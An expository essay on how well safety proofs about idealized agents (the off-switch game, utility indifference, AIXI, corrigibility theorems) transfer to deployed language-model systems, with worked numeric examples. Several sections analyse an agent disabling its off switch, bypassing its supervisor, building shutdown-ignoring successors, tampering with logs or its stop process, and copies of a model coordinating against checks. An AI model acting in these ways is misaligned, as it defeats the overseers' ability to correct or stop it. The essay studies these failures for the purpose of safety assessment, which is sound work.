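# Safety proofs about idealized agents: how much they show about deployed AI systems

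## What a safety proof about an agent says, and what a safety case needs

A safety proof about an artificial agent is a mathematical argument that any agent fitting a certain description will behave in a certain way, such as letting its operators switch it off or keeping the chance of a named accident below a stated limit. The description is an *agent model*, a mathematical account of an agent's options, beliefs, goals and decision rule. Very often it describes an *idealized agent*, which has properties that no physical system has exactly, such as perfect optimization or correct beliefs about every possibility. Companies instead deploy a *learned system*, a neural network whose behaviour comes from training and not from a written decision rule. It runs as a *deployed system*, with software, hardware, tools and users around it. A theorem *transfers* to such a system when its conclusion, or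 a weaker version with a known margin, holds for the system too. The proof alone cannot show whether the theorem transfers, so people who must approve or refuse a system need another way to find out.

### The form of a theorem

Every theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, this conclusion follows". *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) uses a notation from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. It writes $E, M \models P$ to mean that in the environment $E$, the model $M$ satisfies the property $P$. For example, $M$ might be a program whose parts take turns with shared data, $E$ a description of the operating system underneath, and $P$ the property that the parts never all get stuck waiting for one another. A proof covers every input or every run, which testing cannot do for a system of any significant size. But the proof assumes that the descriptions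 of $E$ and $P$ are correct.

Researchers now write many proofs in languages such as Lean and Rocq, where a small program called a proof checker goes through every step. If the checker accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, barring a fault in the checker. This does not show that the proof's descriptions of the machine and its users are accurate, because checking a proof involves no observation of either. Keles (2026) makes the same distinction in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, arguing that the proofs need no outside review but the definitions, the models of the thing under proof and the provers still do. Keles recommends replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with the name of the specific property and object each time.

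### A small agent model

Suppose a warehouse robot carrying parcels has stopped at the entrance to a corridor. The corridor is in one of two *states*, empty or occupied by a person, and the robot has two *actions*, go and wait. Its sensors do not cover the whole corridor, so it has a *belief*, a probability $p$ that someone is in there. A *utility* function assigns a number to each outcome, here 10 for a delivery and −1,000 for driving into an occupied corridor. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1, here 0.9, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. Suppose also that the corridor is always empty one step later, so a robot that waits can then deliver safely.

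The *expected value* of an action is the average of the utilities it may lead to, each weighted by its probability. For going, that is $10(1-p) - 1000p$, or $10 - 1010p$. For waiting, it is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each belief. The best policy here is to go when $p$ is below 1/1,010, because $10 - 1010p$ then exceeds 9, and to wait otherwise.

A modest safety theorem follows. If the robot always takes the action with the higher expected value, and if people are present as often as its probabilities imply, then in the long run it will meet a person on fewer than one in a thousand entries.

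The proof is a few lines of algebra and contains no mistake. But suppose a dirty lens sometimes leads the robot to compute $p = 0.0005$ when the true probability that a person is present is one in fifty. The robot then goes every time and meets a person on about one in fifty of those entries, some twenty times the limit. The theorem is still true, but one of its assumptions has failed, so it gives no information about what will happen. The limit also depends on numbers that somebody chose, such as the discount factor. If that is 0.5, waiting is worth only 5, the robot goes whenever $p$ is below 5/1,010, and the guarantee weakens to about one entry in two hundred.

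Research papers contain much harder proofs of the same form. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops formal safety arguments for an AI component that only makes predictions. One of its conditions is that nobody has adversarially curated the predictor's observations. Its conclusions are that the predictions come close to the probabilities that ideal reasoning from the evidence would give, and that training has little chance of producing a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind a guardrail, it would cause a specified harmful event with a probability above a set threshold. Anyone who wants to rely on the result for a real system has to investigate whether somebody tampered with the data, because mathematics can't settle that.

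### How a language-model agent comes to act

A language-model agent's behaviour comes from training, and nobody writes a belief $p$ or a table of utilities into the agent. In *pretraining*, a program adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. In *reinforcement learning*, which follows, the network produces answers or attempts at tasks, a person or a program scores them, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch such a system. It has a trillion parameters, is pretrained on web text using $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and is then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Developers also connect the network to tools,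 such as a web browser or a command line. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe today's agents as a fixed language model coupled to a general computing device.

This training process uses rewards, and often a discount factor, to score and adjust the network. The finished network doesn't necessarily contain them or pick actions by comparing expected values. It may act as if it compares expected values in the situations it encountered in training, but not in others.

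Textbook agents are divided into labelled parts. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points to designs that separate an agent into predictive models, state estimates, utility functions and policies, so that engineers could verify the parts and combine the guarantees. A trained network has no such labels, and Wing remarks that it is generated by a machine and not necessarily readable by a human. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a tractable theory of such a network is impossible, because it would depend on the values of billions of connection weights. This seems too strong, since researchers can sometimes bound one property of a network without a theory of the whole, but a network of that size is still much harder to analyse than the robot's few lines of algebra.

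Franco and Gershenson show a limit on proving things about a deployed agent directly, without an agent model. No algorithm can predict whether any given agent of this kind will run a particular dangerous program or another with the same meaning. If memory and running time are bounded, an algorithm does exist, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. They also show that agents that are safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. The first two results concern a procedure that must work for every agent, so they do not rule out a proof about one particular agent whose designers kept it simple enough. For the large, open-ended agents now in use, though, theorists will usually have to prove their theorems about a model.

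### Three gaps

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a verification tool: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The tool outputs yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. The output can be correct for the inputs given even if any of them is wrong.

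The agent model in a safety proof can differ from the trained system. In most older applications, engineers knew the system exactly, because it was a C program or a circuit, and the modeller only had to leave out irrelevant detail. With a deep neural network, the modeller first has to find a description of the system, and the network may change when it learns from new data. The warehouse robot that a supplier delivers might run a network trained on recordings of careful driving, and that network may contain no quantity that plays the role of $p$.

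The established way to handle the gap between the modelled and the real environment is to let the model include more behaviour than the world can produce. This works for cache protocols and device drivers. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can define all the relevant variables, and they expect a model broad enough to be safe to produce too many false alarms to be usable. Wing raises a related problem with data, which is that a proof about a learned model needs an assumption about inputs it has not yet received. The obvious assumption is the one its developers already relied on in training, and if it is wrong, it undermines both the system and the proof. In the warehouse, a second person may have followed the first, so the corridor may not be empty one step later.

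The *specification*, the precise statement of the property that the proof establishes, can also differ from what people want. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a component that tells humans from other objects, and conclude that writing one may be needless or even impossible. They advise specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. That is far easier to write down, but a car that never moves satisfies it. The warehouse theorem has the same weakness because it counts only entries into occupied corridors. A robot can maximize expected value with excellent beliefs, in a building that matches the model in every detail, and still wait in front of a fire exit.

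### Verification, validation and the safety case

*Validation vs. Verification*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, defines *verification* as demonstrating that a system meets its specifications and *validation* as demonstrating that it meets the original need. Nagashima's *ProofStudio* (2026) applies this distinction to proofs. Verification establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, while validation concerns whether the statement captures the intended requirement. For a theorem about an agent, validation must also check whether the agent model fits the trained network and whether the environment model fits the place of use. A machine-checked proof therefore completely verifies the agent model but provides no validation. Wing suggests validating an assumption by a different method from the one that produced it, such as statistical tests, or starting from a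 specification short enough to inspect by hand.

A *safety case* combines the results of both. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. A *claim* is a statement about the system that the case has to establish. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the top claim is in effect that the system's yearly probability of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million. *Evidence* is the support offered for a claim, such as test results, expert reports or proofs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines an *argument* as a rule that connects evidence and smaller claims to the claim they support. The case also states its scope. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof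 on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the arguments are convincing.

In a safety case, a theorem supports the claim that if the system and its surroundings are of the kinds the theorem assumes, the accident rate stays below the limit. Concluding that the system is safe enough requires separate evidence that each condition holds, and a reason to think that the limit concerns the right accidents. Buhl and colleagues report a long-standing criticism that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work. A theorem could add to any false assurance, because a reader may extend the certainty of the proof to parts of the argument that it does not cover.

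### Why the assumptions matter more now

For decades, the proof took the most work. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of C code needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and re-verifying the code after one later addition took around a person-year. AI has reduced this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's language model, Claude, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the guarantees cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system.

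*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) observes that generative AI has made candidate proofs easy to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. Those assumptions are a bigger problem for proofs about agents than for proofs about code. The library proofs are about the compiled programs that a computer executes, so the remaining doubts are mostly about the model of the machine and the choice of property. A theorem about an idealized agent is about something nobody deploys. Easier proving will produce more such theorems, and more reliable ones, but it won't make the idealized agent any more like the deployed network.

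The first step in judging a safety theorem about an idealized agent is to list what its proof assumes about the agent, including unstated conditions. The second is to work out mathematically whether the conclusion still holds when an assumption is only roughly true, because testers need to know how close a fit to look for. Experiments on the trained system can then measure that fit. Control engineers have long had to bound the difference between a model and a machine, and their methods offer a way to turn the measurements into a margin that monitoring programs can keep checking while the system runs. The software also needs to be checked for errors introduced between the proved statement and the running program. After these steps, it makes sense to build the theorem into a safety case and decide how much *credit* to give it, meaning how far it may raise justified confidence in a safety claim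 or replace other evidence.

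## Listing what the proof assumes about the agent

Some of a theorem's assumptions usually appear in its statement, after "if" or "suppose". Others are in the definitions, the notation, or what the model leaves out. The off-switch game is a good example for learning to find them because its proof fits in a paragraph. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) responds to an old worry that an agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. The paper shows that a robot has no such reason if it pursues the human's utility, is unsure what that utility is, and treats the human's decision as evidence about it.

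### The off-switch theorem

Suppose the warehouse robot finds a pallet blocking an aisle and could push it aside. Pushing it has utility $U$ for the supervisor, who knows the value of $U$, but the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options. It can push the pallet at once and bypass the supervisor, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the supervisor to let it go ahead, which yields $U$, or press the switch, which yields 0.

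A rational supervisor lets the robot go ahead when $U$ is zero or more and presses the switch when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore yields $\max(U,0)$, the larger of $U$ and 0, and its expected value is $E[\max(U,0)]$. Pushing at once is worth $E[U]$. Now, whatever number $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so

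$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

Waiting is always at least as good as the better of the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative, because the supervisor's decision then sometimes improves on any choice the robot could make in advance.

Suppose the pallet is empty with probability 0.7, which makes pushing it worth 10, and holds glassware with probability 0.3, which makes pushing it worth −20. Pushing at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$. Waiting is worth 6 more than pushing at once, which is exactly the expected breakage that the supervisor prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the standard theorem that a free observation never lowers the expected value of a decision.

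### What the derivation used

The inequality ranks three options. Predicting the robot's action from this ranking requires assuming that the robot always picks the top option, however small the difference. The difference is large in the example, but if the robot were 99.9% sure that the pallet was empty, pushing at once would be worth 9.97 and waiting 9.99. A small arithmetic error could then reverse the robot's choice.

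The averages are over the robot's own belief about $U$, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume is the distribution that $U$ really comes from. Even if the robot's probabilities are wrong, waiting is still the best option according to its belief, as long as that belief leaves both signs of $U$ possible. However, a robot that is certain about $U$ gains nothing by waiting, and a mistaken model of what people value can make it certain when it should be in doubt. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, therefore stresses that theorems of this family depend on the robot's belief about human preferences being correct.

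A bigger assumption is part of the game's definition, so it does not appear among the theorem's conditions. The payoff table has a single number for each outcome, and that number is the utility of both players. The robot therefore has the human's goals from the start and lacks only information about them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting an AI agent to optimize a human's utility function as a difficult open problem in its own right.

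The theorem explicitly assumes a rational human, which involves two separate claims. The robot must believe that the supervisor will press the switch exactly when $U$ is negative, and the supervisor must actually do so. The robot's choice depends only on its belief, while the benefit of waiting depends on the supervisor's actual behavior. "Rational" here also includes knowing $U$, so the supervisor must know what is on the pallet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, where offering the passenger an off switch would be irresponsible.

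Finally, the proof assumes that the robot cannot alter the game. The theorem does cover the most obvious misbehaviour, disabling the switch, because that is one of the robot's options. But the robot cannot describe a full pallet as empty, announce its plan when the supervisor is distracted, or disable the switch and look under the wrapping before deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the last omission, which follows from their assumption that the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If looking settles the matter as reliably as asking does, this fourth option is worth 7, the same as waiting. If the supervisor's delay in answering also reduces the value of waiting by 0.5, to 6.5, the robot does best by disabling its switch and looking.

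Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. The original paper's analysis of fallible humans assumed that the robot's belief was bell-shaped and that human error followed one particular formula. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, called both assumptions unrealistic and worked out the robot's best action for any belief and any rate of human error. Their version still assumes three options and a robot that pursues the human's utility, so a more general theorem can still depend on the assumptions that matter most for a real system.

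### Exact optimization and a fixed utility function

A few idealizations recur throughout agent theory. *Exact optimization* means the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however close the alternatives are. A *fixed utility function* is a single scoring of outcomes that the agent has before it acts and keeps while it learns. A method called *utility indifference* depends heavily on both. It aims to rewrite an agent's utility function so that the agent values being shut down exactly as much as carrying on.

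Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed the method, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analysed it in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$. The programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent then takes a second action. It has a utility function $U_N$ for normal work and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent's score is $U_N$. If somebody does, it is $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on the first action:

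$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

If normal work scores 100 on average and a clean shutdown scores 1, the correction adds 99 to the shutdown score, so the agent expects 100 whether or not somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down once somebody presses the button, and that it will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

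Exact optimization makes this guarantee fragile. In the pallet example, the robot lost 6 units by bypassing the supervisor. An indifferent agent loses nothing by interfering with the button, so any calculation error or slight side benefit can determine whether it interferes. Carey notes that the action such an agent selects will often be undefined.

An exact optimizer will also find every flaw in its utility function, and Soares and colleagues found two serious ones. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average over unpressed cases is 10. The correction credits the agent with 10 in the pressed cases too, so it builds the arm. The other flaw concerns machines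 that the agent sets up. If it writes control software for construction equipment, it will not give up any normal utility to make that equipment obey a shutdown command. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use the term "effective disbelief" for behaviour as if some event could never happen, and an agent that thinks the button will stay unpressed has no reason to prepare for a press. A weaker optimizer might never think of the arm, so a departure from the ideal does not always make a system more dangerous.

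In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give conditions under which utility indifference works. The human must stay vigilant and remain able to shut down the agent and any subagents. The agent must consider every human instruction possible and must lose nothing by being cautious. They call the condition about vigilance and control a bridging assumption. With it, the theorem assumes much of what a reader might have expected it to prove.

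The proof assumes exact optimization, whereas a trained network at most tends towards high-scoring behaviour. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so it can act differently in the same situation. A counterpart to the fixed utility function is harder to find. Armstrong's method requires someone to read and change that function, but a trained network may not contain one. Developers could add the correction to the reward during training, but the theorem is about the utility that the finished agent maximizes. Armstrong also warned that an agent that redesigns itself may undermine the correction, for instance by raising the value of defecting in situations that the correction does not cover.

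### Beliefs that include the truth

*AIXI*, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, carries optimization to its limit under uncertainty about everything. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use it as their main example of what current theories of rational agents take for granted. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,C(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

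The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program for a universal computer $C$ and represents one way the world might work. It takes the agent's actions $a$ as input and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program has half of that. The sum excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. The alternating sums and maxima on the left describe how AIXI plans. For each action, it averages over what might happen next, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step up to the last one, $m$.

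Theorems about how well AIXI acts need *realizability*, the assumption that the agent's initial beliefs give the true environment a nonzero probability. Consider a learner with only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the coin is fair, the odds wander without limit. After a run with ten more heads than tails, the learner is about 98% sure of the first hypothesis, and at some later time it will be just as sure of the second, however much data it has already seen. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the possible results of failed realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and mistakes about what causes what.

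One guarantee about prediction holds even without realizability. A learner that gives another predictor an initial weight of 1/1,024 will have a total logarithmic loss at most 10 bits higher than that predictor's, however long it runs. But safety theorems are mostly about actions, and Demski and Garrabrant report that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. New work still commonly makes this assumption. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that an agent that learns the values of actions directly, without a model of its environment, comes close to optimal in the long run. Their proof also assumes realizability, which game theorists call a "grain of truth".

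That condition is much harder to meet when the environment contains other learners. The agent's hypotheses must then include the others' strategies, which depend on the others' beliefs about the agent. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a large enough set of strategies in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The set contains every strategy a computer could follow and the best responses of players whose beliefs range over the whole set. So the assumption is at least consistent, which earlier impossibility results had put in doubt.

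A trained network has no list of hypotheses to inspect, so the nearest practical question is whether its training prepared it for the situations it will meet. Other learners also make that preparation harder. Users adapt to a deployed model, and some search for wording that gets around its restrictions, so data from before the release cannot fully represent what they will try.

### Unlimited computation

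AIXI is uncomputable, which means that no program can carry out its formula exactly, however long it runs. Even agents with ordinary beliefs are usually assumed to have *logical omniscience*, which means that they know every consequence of what they believe. The usual argument for probabilistic beliefs relies on this assumption. According to that argument, if someone's beliefs break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Demski and Garrabrant point out that following the rules protects an agent only if it has worked out all the consequences of its beliefs, because otherwise a bookmaker who has worked out more of them can still sell it a losing set.

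The construction by Wyeth and colleagues has a similar drawback. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the device themselves, and that answers randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. They show that their strategies are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce approximations that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell at any stage how close it has come. This is an advance in theory, but someone who has to approve a system by a certain date can't get a safety margin from an approximation of unknown accuracy.

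A neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, and can do more by writing out its reasoning. It may know all the premises of an argument and still miss the conclusion. If a safety theorem derives good behaviour from what the agent would conclude, it doesn't apply to an agent that has not reached that conclusion. The off-switch robot, for example, has to work out that its supervisor's decision carries information. If it knows the supervisor is competent but never makes that inference, it has no reason to wait for the decision.

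Nobody proposes to run AIXI, and its defenders don't think the objection about computation is decisive. Demski and Garrabrant compare the dispute to one between a programmer who complains that a model could never run and a theorist who only wants to understand something that practical programs share. They add that whatever makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike the thing being studied. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, the launch statement of a safety laboratory devoted to the theory, states a belief that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. It acknowledges that this claim needs more rigour, and its open questions include how limits on computation interact with the preference for simple programs. Even if the belief is right, applying a theorem about the limit to a real system requires further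 argument, because the system's distance from that limit is unknown.

### A clean boundary between agent and world

AIXI affects its environment only through its actions, and the environment affects AIXI only through observations and rewards. Nothing in the environment can change AIXI's decision procedure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant use the same comparison and contrast the player with an *embedded* agent, which is part of the world it acts on. An embedded agent has no clearly defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its world, is made of the same materials, and can reason about and change itself.

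Losing the boundary makes even "choose the best action" hard to define, because the phrase assumes a function that gives an outcome for each action. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the 5 yields one amount, taking the 10 yields another, and the first amount is larger. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

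The agent would find any proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0", and would then take the 5. Taking the 5 would make the sentence true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's own rules of reasoning are enough to show that if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, the sentence therefore has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5.

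Researchers have long assumed that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but when Wyeth announced his paper with Hutter, he said he had looked for a solid formal proof of this and found none. They studied a variant that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict. Because the agent is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, its own behaviour falls outside them, and realizability fails. In an extremely simple environment, where each percept repeats the last action, some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever learning the rule, though nobody knows whether it would ever choose them. After a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities sum to one, the agent learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The failure is therefore less certain than the literature had suggested, but the variant also lacks the guarantees that hold for the original AIXI.

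Other versions of AIXI come closer to being embedded. Wyeth and Hutter favour one that uses reflective oracles, which restores realizability but still assumes unlimited computation. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes much further and describes an agent that its environment computes and can modify. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Anyone who wants a more realistic safety theorem faces the same difficulty, since less can be proved from fewer assumptions.

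Dropping the assumption that an agent is separate from its world can also reverse a conclusion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) analyses agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In classical theory, which treats each agent as separate from its world, the rational choice is to defect. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues mention that such similarity arises naturally among AI systems built on the same base model. A safety proof in which one copy of a model checks another would be unreliable if it assumed that the two copies act independently.

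The boundary between a deployed language-model agent and its environment depends partly on permissions. An agent with a command line can issue commands that affect the computers it runs on. Unless its developers have prevented it, those commands may affect the process that stops the agent, the log its overseers read, or the file that contains its instructions. A formal model that treats the agent and environment as separate can leave out all of these effects.

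### Assumptions inside definitions

The list of actions in the off-switch game is a definition that contains an assumption about what robots can do. Definitions of safety terms need the same scrutiny. In the simplest model that Soares and colleagues use, certain final actions count as "shutting down". An agent that has already built a successor that ignores the button can satisfy this definition by performing one of those actions while the successor carries on. Their fuller model therefore lets the shutdown score depend on earlier actions too, though they admit it is unrealistic to assume anyone can write down that score. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it stops every machine at once.

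The conclusion of a more recent theorem depends heavily on how the agent is defined. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. The most heavily weighted utility is +1 if the agent waits for the human, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. The others reward keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task, whose value lies between $-B$ and $B$. The theorem states that every optimal policy waits.

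The main step compares the utility the agent gains by waiting with the most it could lose. Waiting gains $2\alpha_1$ over the alternatives and does not harm the switch. The agent could lose at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$ on truthfulness, side effects and the task. Nayebi assumes that $\alpha_1$ is more than half of that sum, so waiting has the higher utility. The proof is useful because it shows designers how large the weights have to be. But the agent waits because its utility function rewards waiting, and the theorem gives no independent reason to expect an agent with other goals to wait.

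Under the proof's definition of "truthful", a message is true if it matches the state of the world and the agent's observations. Messages belong to a finite formal language in which every sentence has a fixed meaning, so the proof covers an assistant that writes ordinary English only if somebody supplies those meanings. The one-step game also excludes successors by definition, which Nayebi acknowledges, but a later theorem addresses them. Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalization. That seems optimistic, because the task includes giving a network these five utilities.

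### A checklist

These questions apply to any theorem about an agent, and a reader can answer most of them from the paper alone.

1. Write out the conclusion in full. Is it about the best action, about every optimal policy, or about what a system will do?
2. List the actions available to the agent. Then name something the deployed system can do that is missing from the list, such as editing a file, persuading a user or starting a copy of itself.
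3. For each probability and each average, find out whether it describes the agent's belief or the world. Does the proof need the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses?
4. Whose utility appears in the formulas, how did the agent come to have it, and what keeps it fixed?
5. What does the agent have to compute, and could any machine do it in the time available?
6. What does the model place beyond the agent's influence? Check the off switch, the reward signal, the agent's own code and the overseer's judgement.
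7. Look up the definition of every ordinary word in the conclusion, such as "shutdown" or "truthful". Try to think of a case that fits the definition and defeats its purpose.
8. Next to each assumption, write down an observation of the deployed system that would count against it. If you can't think of one, no experiment will be able to support the assumption either.

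## Working out whether the conclusion survives when an assumption is only roughly true

No deployed system will satisfy every assumption of a safety proof exactly. Supervisors sometimes press the wrong button, and a learned estimate of what people want will contain some error. Some conclusions still hold when the errors are large, but a single rare error is enough to reverse others.

### A supervisor who makes mistakes

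In the pallet example, pushing is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 7. Suppose instead that the supervisor chooses wrongly with probability $p$, whatever the pallet holds. A good push then goes ahead with probability $1-p$ and a bad one with probability $p$, so waiting is worth

$$0.7\times 10\times(1-p)\;-\;0.3\times 20\times p \;=\; 7-13p.$$

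Pushing at once is still worth 1, so waiting is better as long as $p$ is below 6/13, or about 0.46. In this example, the conclusion of the off-switch theorem holds even for a supervisor who is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

A more confident robot tolerates much less human error. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, pushing at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth $9.8-10.2p$, so $p$ has to be below about 0.04 for waiting to be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human. A robot that learns more about pallets every week could therefore start out deferring to its supervisor and later stop, even if its goal and the supervisor's reliability stay the same.

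The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. Wängberg and colleagues give the value of waiting when the supervisor's error rate differs between good and bad actions (their theorem statement gets one probability wrong, but the proof has it right). If the surer robot's supervisor stops every bad push but also one good push in twenty, waiting is worth $9.8\times 0.95 = 9.31$, slightly less than the 9.4 for pushing at once. The robot therefore expects to do better by bypassing the supervisor, even though the supervisor would stop every dangerous push.

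Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who approves an action of utility $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta = 5$, the supervisor approves a good push 88% of the time and a bad one about 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.1 to the first robot and about 8.6 to the surer one, but only the first robot defers.

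A designer could make the robot more tolerant of human error by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that point makes the robot more willing to wait but reduces the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

### A sign error in the robot's goals

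So far only the supervisor has made mistakes, but in Carey's game the robot can be wrong about what is good. A number $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, describes what the human wants, and only the human knows its value. The robot can choose a safe route, worth 1 to the human, or a risky route, worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The human first recommends a route, and a correctly built robot uses the recommendation to infer $\theta$. But with probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot's formula for the risky route is $2+52\theta$. The robot doesn't know that its formula might be wrong.

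A faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human recommends, because by its formula that route is worth 2 or 54, and both exceed 1. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the human loses 50. The best the human can hope for in the other games is 2 whenever $\theta$ is 0, which is half the time, and 1 in the remaining 45%. The average is

$$0.5\times 2 + 0.45\times 1 - 0.05\times 50 = -1.05.$$

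No human policy can make this game worth playing.

Carey then adds a point on the risky route where the human can order the robot to shut down, and shutting down is worth 0. Under the faulty robot's formula, carrying on is best for either value of $\theta$, so the robot can only interpret the order as a human mistake. It carries on, and the game still has a negative value.

A cruder design does better. Suppose the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down whenever it is ordered to, regardless of what it calculates. The human can then always recommend the safe route and order a shutdown if the robot sets out on the risky one. The outcome is worth 1 when the robot is sound and 0 when it is faulty, so the game's expected value is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$.

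That fix works only if the faulty robot can't bypass the place where it would receive the shutdown order. If it can, it will, and the human again has no winning policy. Carey tries two repairs. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes both sound and faulty robots shut down, so the game is worth nothing. The second is the simplest form of utility indifference, and its result depends on small details of the robot's incentives. The human can win if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but not if the robot can benefit slightly from reusing the button's parts.

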